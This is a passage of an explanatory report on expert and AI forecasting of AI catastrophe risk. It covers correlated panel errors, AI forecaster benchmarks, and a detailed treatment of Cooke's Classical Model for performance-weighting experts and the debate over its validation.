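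People outside the companies have interests too. Safety researchers and risk consultants depend on funders and clients who take the risks seriously. The Delphi study acknowledges that some biases may have inflated its experts' estimates. A bank funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

On LEAP's early questions, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between groups were rarely statistically significant. Excluding company staff would therefore lose inside knowledge to remove a bias that has not shown up so far. A panel can include them and publish their answers separately, so that readers can see whether they differ from other panelists on questions about harm.

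### Why a larger panel may add little

Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Adding more people to the panel does not remove errors that everyone shares.

Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

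σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m completely independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 300 people with r = 0.3, this is 300/90.7, or about 3.3. Adding more people can never raise it above 1/r.

| Panel size | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
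| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Nine people whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth more than 300 people whose errors correlate at 0.3. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, so it is only a rough guide for a real panel. We also don't know the correlation r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because estimating it would take many resolved questions.

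Some causes of shared error are easy to find. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours AI would assist, it showed everyone a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the paper behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%, so everyone who reasoned upwards from 2% probably started too low. Experts also read the same papers and try the same models. Discussion can improve each person's answer while making their remaining errors more alike.

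r can be high even when a panel disagrees widely, because forecasts that differ by a factor of three can still all be too low. Disagreement between LEAP's experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Yet the best FrontierMath score passed the top of the typical expert's range for 2027 more than a year early.

This makes the usual margin of error too small. It is calculated from the spread of answers within a panel, which reflects only the part of the error that people don't share, with variance σ²(1 − r). For 300 people with r = 0.3, that calculation gives a standard error of 0.048σ, but the true figure is 0.55σ, more than eleven times as large.

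The Delphi study's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It doesn't account for all such experts being too worried, or not worried enough. The study cautions that its figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

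Adding experts from other fields can help much more than adding experts from the same field. A very large panel of computer scientists whose errors correlate at 0.5 is worth two independent people. If the panel is instead split equally among computer scientists, economists, security specialists and epidemiologists, and errors correlate at 0.5 within each field but only 0.1 between fields, the average correlation is (0.5 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 0.2, and the panel is worth five independent people.

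The benefit of drawing on several fields depends on the fields making different mistakes. If errors correlate at 0.4 between fields, the same panel is only as informative as 2.4 independent forecasters. LEAP's four fields gave such similar forecasts that its panel may be closer to this case. Specialists in the harms might add more variety than a fifth group of people who follow AI.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve the panel's average if their errors are different enough from the other members'. If two people's errors correlate at 0.1, the average of their estimates will beat the better person's alone as long as the other's typical error is less than about 1.6 times as large. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the limit falls to 1.05 times. An organiser can therefore accept much more inaccuracy from someone with a different perspective than from someone who thinks like the rest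 of the panel.

Separate studies can share errors too if they draw on the same circle of people, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Malcolm Murray, for example, led the cybersecurity study and co-authored the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's co-authors served on its panel.

### How well AI forecasters do on short-run questions

LEAP's median expert spends 44 minutes on each monthly survey. An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions and update every answer the next day. If it is accurate enough, it could keep a panel's estimates current between surveys.

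The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Half the questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

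The human forecasts in this comparison were two years old. The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the superforecasters' objections to this method, including that each adjustment adds uncertainty. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute had acknowledged the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

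A more serious criticism is that forecasters can do fairly well on the market questions by repeating the market's own probability, which each question provides from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the market probability they had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market when tested alone.

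The benchmark's simplest entrants got nearly all their skill from the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without being given the market price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that one older model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market's.

Access to market prices doesn't make the comparison between AI and superforecasters unfair, because the superforecasters saw them too. But it makes the results less relevant to AI risk, since there is no well-tested market price for a catastrophe by 2050. The leading systems search for evidence and combine several models, so they would probably lose less accuracy than the baseline models if they had no price to use. ForecastBench's published results don't show how much less.

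Metaculus's FutureEval contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts because bots and professionals answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. By summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots had almost caught up with a team of ten professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question. But when Wilson pooled all 274 of that summer's bots, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

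Metaculus had examined team size more closely in the spring, ranking the bots on one set of questions and testing teams of the highest-ranked on 99 others. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Beyond ten, the scores got worse until they levelled off at about 50 bots. Combining a few good bots with somewhat different errors improved on the best bot's score, but each bot added after that was weaker, and its errors weren't different enough to compensate.

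The near-tie in spring does not rule out a human lead, since the 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Individual professionals held nine of the top ten places that spring and six in the summer.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and bots, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged them close to human performance. He was working with an AI forecasting company by then, but the contest results support his judgment. For questions that resolve within months, a small team of the best AI forecasters is now worth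 including on a panel.

### Should AI models forecast AI catastrophes?

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts from AI models. It uses the four models that score highest on a general index of AI ability, with at most one from each model family, and reports the unweighted median of their forecasts. The forecasts run weekly, and each model searches the web and writes a short justification (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

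The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with answers LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Forecast | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
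| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models can also answer conditional questions that would tire out a human panel. Each model forecast the best score on the ability index six months ahead, then estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 assuming the score reached the 75th percentile of that forecast. This assumption raised the estimated chance by a factor of 1.42. People could use an estimate like this to decide in advance how much to worry if AI improves faster than expected.

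Language models can also simulate experts. Murray and colleagues gave models the roles of different cybersecurity experts and asked them the same questions that their nine human experts had answered. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, so they predicted less total risk. The gap grew as the AI abilities in question became more advanced. The models also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for the most capable AI, where evidence is scarcest and the ranges should arguably be widest.

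As with Kauk's 241 language models, a large number of AI forecasters may be worth only a few independent forecasters because they learn from similar data. AIRO has only four models, from two companies: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. If their errors correlated at 0.8, the four would be worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and 241 such models would be worth 1.25. Web searches may raise the correlation, since every model can find the same published expert surveys.

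The four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This spread is a problem for a dashboard that tracks changes in risk. If a new model replaces Opus 5 and gives a higher forecast, the median may rise even though nothing in the world has changed. Running each old model alongside its replacement for a while would separate the effect of the switch from the effect of real events.

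Neither AI models nor human experts have a record of forecasting rare catastrophes. This is therefore not a reason to prefer humans, but it limits what ForecastBench and FutureEval can establish. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so models are tested on unlikely events. But the models can usually start from the market price, and scores barely differ between forecasts of such low probabilities. There is also no evidence yet that short-run accuracy is a better guide to long-run risk estimates for AI models than it was for people in the XPT.

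Models are also being used to estimate the dangers of systems like themselves, and the companies that train them have a commercial interest in the estimates. Training affects a model's output about AI risk, even if nobody intends it to. Results so far show no consistent bias towards low estimates. AIRO's models produced higher risk estimates than LEAP's experts, while the simulated cybersecurity experts produced lower ones than the humans. But a bias common to all leading models would be hard to detect, because there is no neutral model to compare them with.

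These problems are a good reason to publish AI forecasts of catastrophe beside the human ones, as AIRO does, instead of combining them into one number. If a decision-maker needs a single figure, the AI models together should count as one or two panel members, however many there are. Otherwise an organiser could change the result by running more models.

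## How does weighting by seed questions work?

An organiser can weight a panel's members with the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The method weights each expert by their calibration and informativeness on the seed questions. It produces weights from any set of seed questions, so organisers have to test separately whether the weights improve the final answer and whether experts' performance on questions about AI indicates anything about how well they judge the risk of AI catastrophe.

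The experts must not know the answers to the seed questions, but they should be able to work out a sensible range. According to Hanea and Nane (2021) in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the best seeds are predictions from the same field as the target question. If the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, a good seed is a recent vaccination figure from an official report due next month. Hanea and Nane also advise putting seeds and targets in exactly the same format, since skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another.

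### The calibration score

For each of N seed questions, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall in these intervals with probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts how many truths fell in each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares, s. The gap between the observed and expected shares is

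I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum.

A gap of a given size is more damning with 100 questions than with ten. If the truths fell independently with probabilities p, the quantity 2N·I(s, p) would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's value:

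Cal = P(χ²₃ > 2N·I(s, p))

A score near 0 means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do this badly by chance. The score is not the probability that the expert is well calibrated.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, one true answer falls below her 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above her 95th. The gap is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten seeds. A perfect score of 1 requires exactly 5% of the true answers to fall in each outer interval, which takes at least 20 seeds.

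Expert B's four ranges, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 2, 3 and 5 of the true answers, so half the answers are above B's 95th percentile. The gap is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.867. Multiplying by 20 gives 17.3, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.0006.

The score depends only on the four counts. B would get the same 0.0006 if the counts were 5, 3, 2 and 0, and a truth just above the 95th percentile counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gives the same ranges as someone with A's pattern, but whose medians are exactly right on four questions. A truth equal to the median counts towards the lower interval, so the pattern becomes 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops to 0.39. They advise against drawing strong conclusions from a difference like that, but it still affects the weights. If the two experts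 were equally informative, the one with four perfect medians would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

### The information score

An expert's information score measures how far their distribution departs from an even spread over a background range. The analyst sets this range separately for each question, starting with the lowest and highest values among all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, if known. The analyst then extends the range at each end by an overshoot, usually 10% of the distance between those two values. If the lowest value is 10 and the highest is 60, the background range is 5 to 65.

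The expert's percentiles cut the background range into four pieces. If r₁ to r₄ are the pieces' shares of its width, the information score for the question is

Inf = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions. Take a percentage with a background range of 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, for a score of 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2) = 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score.

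A wide range can score well too. An answer of 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, Hanea and Nane recommend measuring the background range on a logarithmic scale.

Each expert's information score depends on the rest of the panel. If one member gives an extremely high 95th percentile, the background range stretches and everyone else's information score rises. Analysts therefore can't strictly compare information scores between studies.

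### From scores to weights

An expert's weight, before dividing by the panel's total, is

w = Cal × Inf if Cal is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where α is a cutoff. If A and B have the same information score and both clear the cutoff, A gets 99.93% of the weight and B gets 0.07%. B could not realistically make up the difference with narrower ranges, since that would take an information score about 1,400 times as high as A's. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, a factor of only 15. Information therefore matters mainly between experts with similar calibration.

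The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but gives a different result. Suppose one expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another gives 40, 50 and 60. With equal weights, averaging the percentiles gives a 90% range of 22.5 to 42.5, most of which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives about 6 to 59, which preserves their disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaged percentiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

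The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff α. The lowest score keeps everyone in the pool, the next lowest drops one person, and the highest keeps only the best-calibrated expert. The analyst then scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and picks the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. This product overstates the pool's performance because the analyst uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

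This procedure often drops good experts. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that it typically leaves only one or two with any weight. In a study of whether invasive Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, 11 fisheries experts answered seed questions about things like the amount of walleye in the lake. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives their scores, including these five:

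| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0% |
| 9 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 1.38 | 0.000003 | 0% |

Expert 4 got all the weight even though Experts 8 and 9 had slightly higher products, because the cutoff applies to calibration alone. An organiser who finds this too severe can set a fixed cutoff, such as 0.05, and keep every expert who scores above it.

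Experts with zero weight still affect the result because their answers help set the background ranges. In a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, only two experts had any weight in the final pool. Hanea and Nane found that removing an expert with zero weight from the panel cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

So far each expert has had the same weight on every question, which Cooke calls a global weight. Item weights use the expert's information score on each question instead of their average score. Suppose two experts have equal calibration and equal average information, but one scores 0.55 for information on a target question and the other 1.15. Global weights give them 50% each, while item weights give them 32% and 68% on that question.

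Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on a question they know little about by giving a wider range. This only helps if experts can tell when they know little. Item weights also reward a narrow range on the target question, where overconfidence can't be checked against a known answer.

### How sharp the rule is with few seeds

The organiser's choice of seed questions can matter as much as the experts' skill. Suppose that, on some of the questions that surprised B, the true answers fell in A's two middle intervals. The table shows how the weights would change if the organiser left out two or four of these questions, assuming equal information scores and no cutoff.

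| Questions left out | A's truths | B's truths | A's calibration | B's calibration | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 0.07% |
| Two | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 3 | 0.69 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
| Four | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 55% |

Leaving out two questions multiplies B's weight by more than 60, and leaving out four puts B ahead. With a cutoff of 0.05, B would get no weight with ten or eight questions, but more than half the weight with six. Even an honest organiser's choice of ten questions is partly arbitrary.

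Real studies can show similar swings. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives an example with eight experts and 23 seed questions. Removing one question at a time moved one expert's weight between 41% and 100%, and another's between 0% and 59%. In the carp study, by contrast, Expert 4 kept all the weight whichever question the analysts removed.

More seed questions make it easier to tell good experts from bad ones. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher calibration score with five seeds and a 14% chance with ten. Ten is the usual number, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there is time. They show that the chi-squared approximation is poor with only ten.

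Extra seed questions help less when the same factor determines several of the answers. The calibration score treats all the questions as independent, so it counts B's five high-side surprises as five separate failures even if one unexpected development caused them all.

### In what sense honesty pays

The Classical Model derives weights from a score that, in the long run, rewards experts for giving the percentiles they actually believe. An analyst could instead search for the weights that give the pool the best score on the seed questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* rejects this approach because the resulting weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did, and because experts might skew their answers to get a result they wanted.

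The Brier score rewards honesty on every question. The Classical Model's guarantee is weaker, since it covers a whole set of answers and holds only as the number of seed questions becomes very large. In that limit, experts who regard the questions as independent maximise their expected score only by stating the percentiles they believe.

Colson and Cooke note that the guarantee also requires a cutoff above zero. Without one, an expert could in principle offset any calibration failure by narrowing their ranges enough, because the information score has no upper limit.

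Five or even ten seed questions are too few to count as a long run. In Cooke's simulations with five seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert has an average calibration score of 0.50. An expert whose stated 5th and 95th percentiles are really the 10th and 90th averages 0.41. But if the expert's belief is a bell curve centred on 50, on a background range of 0 to 100, stating this narrower range could raise the information score from 0.55 to 0.76. The expected product of the two scores then rises from 0.28 to 0.31, so the expert scores better by mildly overstating their certainty.

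Greater exaggeration doesn't help the expert. Stating the 20th and 80th percentiles as the 5th and 95th raises the information score to about 1.13, but the average calibration score falls to 0.23 and the product of the two scores falls to 0.26. With enough seed questions, even mild exaggeration stops helping, because the expert's calibration score approaches zero.

### Simpler ways to use a track record

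When the seeds are yes-or-no questions, an organiser can base weights on Brier scores, though there is no standard formula for doing so. If one expert has an average Brier score of 0.10 and another 0.20, weights proportional to 1 divided by the score are 67% and 33%, while weights proportional to 1 minus the score are 53% and 47%. Both formulas favour the better-scoring expert far less than the Classical Model does.

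Brier scores can also favour an expert who is less well calibrated. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, giving probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% on 100 days each. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster predicts. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17.

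Nane and Cooke take this as a reason not to weight experts by Brier scores. But the second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and so would be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An insurer who needs the probability itself would prefer the first. Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe is more like the insurer's problem, because the choice between precautions may depend on whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

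Contribution weighting judges people by their effect on the group. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, score a crowd's average forecast from 0 to 100, which for a yes-or-no question is 100 minus 100 times its Brier score. A member's contribution is

C = average of (crowd's score with the member − crowd's score without the member)

over the questions that member answered. Members with a negative contribution get no weight, and the rest get weights proportional to their contributions.

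Suppose four people give an event a 30% chance, a fifth gives it 80%, and it happens. The crowd's average is 40%, which scores 64. Without the fifth person, the average would be 30%, which scores 51, so the fifth person's contribution is +13. Each of the others contributes about −3. If the event had not happened, the fifth person's contribution would have been −7. People gain most when they are right and the crowd is wrong, and little when they agree with the crowd.

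Budescu and Chen tested this on forecasts of 104 current events, using the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. They calculated the weights for each event from the other events. The plain average scored 83.7 and contribution weighting scored 88.3. An equally weighted average of the roughly 220 people with positive contributions scored 86.5, so more than half of the gain came from choosing whom to include. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than the plain average, scoring 77.4 with all 420 people and 80.1 with the best 220.

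They think individual scores worked badly because forecasters tend to be right or wrong together, which leaves little difference between their scores. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so a high score could reflect easy questions. Comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without a forecaster on the same question reduces that problem. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

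Contribution weighting works only if some of the forecasters know something about the subject. Budescu and Chen also tested it on forecasts that professionals gave the European Central Bank between 1999 and 2011. For inflation, contribution weighting raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0, and an equal average of the six best contributors reached 62.6. For economic growth, it raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.5, which is below the 57.2 that someone would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability.

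Contribution scores also give people a reason to exaggerate. The crowd's expected score is highest when its average matches the true probability, so members maximise their expected contribution by moving the average to their own belief. If four people say 30% and a fifth believes 40%, the fifth does best by saying 80%, which brings the average to 40%. Hiding everyone's answers until all are submitted makes this harder.

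## Does performance weighting beat equal weighting in stable fields?

Performance weighting usually beats equal weighting when the training and test questions come from the same field at the same time. The advantage is large on the questions used to set the weights and much smaller on other questions, where it comes mostly from narrower ranges. The advantage also depends on having at least one very good expert on the panel.

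### Results on the questions that set the weights

Colson and Cooke compared the two methods on 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive fish and childhood obesity. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. The exception was a four-person panel on children's health insurance in Nebraska.

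The case for performance weighting is based on how poorly most individual experts do. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, usually defined as having a calibration score of at least 0.05.

The equally weighted pools were much better calibrated than the individual experts, reaching a calibration score of 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. Averaging several overconfident experts' distributions gives a wider one, which is more likely to contain the truth but may be too wide to be useful. Performance weighting therefore has more room to improve on equal weighting by narrowing the ranges than by improving calibration.

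Searching for the best-scoring cutoff makes performance weighting look better than it is. When Colson and Cooke skipped that search, the equally weighted pool had the better calibration score in 30% of the studies.

### Testing the weights on other questions

The best test would score both pools on the target questions, but the answers to those questions are rarely known in time. Analysts use cross-validation instead. They set the weights using some of the seed questions (the training set) and score both pools on the rest (the test set). With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two, and they average the results over all 45.

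A small training set can't separate good experts from lucky ones, so the weights swing from one split to the next. A small test set can't separate a good pool from a bad one. With only ten seeds, fixing one problem makes the other worse. Colson and Cooke tried a range of splits:

| Share of seeds used for training | Studies where performance weighting led (of 33) | Typical ratio of its combined score to equal weighting's |
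|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

They prefer the 80% split because its weights are fairly stable and close to those the full study would use, and they think the remaining questions are enough to compare the two pools. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would lead in 26 or more studies only about one time in a thousand. But in a 2013 review, Cooke had recommended keeping at least eight seeds for testing, which leaves only two of ten for training. At that 20% split, a lead in 19 or more studies would happen by chance about one time in four.

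*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80% test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of them. Its average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but its higher information score outweighed this. In the 33 earlier studies, it had been about twice as informative as equal weighting, which Cooke and colleagues say is roughly equivalent to halving the width of the 90% ranges.

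A short test makes this trade look better than it is. Consider a severely overconfident pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low. On two test questions, its calibration score would average 0.33, compared with 0.56 for a perfectly calibrated pool. If the overconfident pool were twice as informative, it would win. Most of these studies had only two or three test questions in the 80% split, so a win doesn't rule out serious overconfidence. This matters to anyone preparing for a rare disaster, because the disaster may lie outside the narrower range.

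Studies with more seeds give more reassuring results. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) took 13 older studies with at least 16 seeds each, split the seeds in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Its calibration score was better in 13, worse in 7 and the same in 6. With enough seeds, then, performance weighting can give narrower ranges without worse calibration, but most studies have about ten seeds.

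### The critics and leave-one-out

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask whether performance weighting's advantage would hold on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well 21% of the time. Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but noted that Clemen had not explained how he chose the 14 studies.

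Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same leave-one-out method on more studies. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009) covered 40 studies, and the advantage was no longer significant. Lin and Cheng question whether the gain justifies the work of writing and scoring seed questions. They also found that performance-weighted and equally weighted pools both beat the best single expert. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those published for the same studies, which suggests an error in someone's code.

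Cooke's main objection is that leave-one-out is biased against performance weighting. Removing a question raises the weight of experts who got it wrong, and the analyst then tests the new weights on that question. In his coin example, one expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Each expert's weight depends on how probable their forecast made the results, so the two get equal weights and the pool gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Whichever toss is removed, the pool gives its actual result the same 32% chance. Over all ten tosses, the weighted pool therefore scores about 87 times worse than a pool that always gives heads a 50% chance, measured by the probability each gave the results.

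The example is less damaging to leave-one-out than it appears, because it assumes a perfectly even result. If a fair coin landed heads eight times out of ten, leave-one-out would favour the weighted pool over equal weights by about seven to one, even though the weighted pool would do worse on future tosses. These opposite errors tend to cancel over many sets of tosses, but they may not for the Classical Model, because its calibration score isn't a simple sum over questions. Cooke is right that leave-one-out can mislead in a particular study, but the coin example doesn't show that this explains the critics' results.

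In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani ran a fuller test using every possible split of the seeds. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. According to Cooke's review, performance weighting had the higher combined score in 45 of 62 studies. Some of the 62 were parts of a single large study with the same experts, so Colson and Cooke removed them, along with duplicates, and added 33 studies of their own. Performance weighting led in 54 of the resulting 73. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 40,000 times.

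This answers Clemen's question by showing that the advantage survives on new seeds, though it shrinks. Most of the favourable analyses come from Cooke, who invented the method, and people who have worked with him. But the data are public, so critics can check them.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raise a different objection, which more cross-validation can't settle. They argue that real expertise in a subject is very hard to measure, so weights based on such a measure are unlikely to help much. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored the public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), whose full title adds that only experimental evidence will settle the matter. An experiment could vary how closely the seeds resemble the target questions and measure when the weights stop helping. Finished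 studies can't easily do that, because their analysts chose seeds they already considered relevant.

### Could the differences between experts be chance?

If experts' performance differs only by luck, there is no reason to weight them differently. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether luck could explain the differences within each panel. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the real experts' answers to the same number of imaginary experts. One imaginary expert might get Anna's answer to the first question, Ben's to the second and Carla's to the third. They did this 1,000 times per panel and compared the imaginary experts' calibration scores with those of the real experts.

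Shuffling breaks up any consistent skill. If the real experts differ only by luck, a panel's average calibration score and the gap between its best and worst members should each be higher than in a shuffled panel about half the time. Across 44 studies, the real panels had higher average scores, more varied scores, higher top scores and lower bottom scores than chance would explain.

Cooke and colleagues repeated the test with 49 studies. In 20 of them, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the panels, the experts may not really differ from one another.

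The test shows that some experts do consistently better across one set of questions, but lasting skill may not be the reason. An expert who was tired or rushed that day might do badly on all ten questions, and shuffling would break up that pattern just as it would break up one caused by skill. A second elicitation some months later would help to distinguish lasting skill from a bad day.

Experts can differ in skill while ten questions are still too few to weight them well. Rejecting luck as the explanation for their scores therefore doesn't reject the assumption that equal weighting is at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues say it does. In one study in both datasets, 14 experts assessed volcanic hazards around Naples. Their average calibration score was higher than in 97.9% of the shuffled panels, so they almost certainly differed. Yet performance weighting did worse than equal weighting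 at every training size that Colson and Cooke report.

### How much weighting improves a best estimate

Many people who consult experts want a single number. The usual method is to average the experts' best guesses, which Cooke and colleagues represent by their medians. They compared this with pooling the experts' whole distributions first and then taking the median of the pool. The table converts their results into typical errors:

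| Method | Typical error compared with averaging the medians |
|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 100% |
| Median of the equally weighted pool | 68% |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 61% |

Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, because averaging the medians produced errors 1.46 and 1.65 times as large as those from the other two methods. Most of the improvement comes from pooling whole distributions, which doesn't require seed questions. Performance weighting reduces the remaining error by only about 12%, and that figure comes from the same questions used to set the weights.

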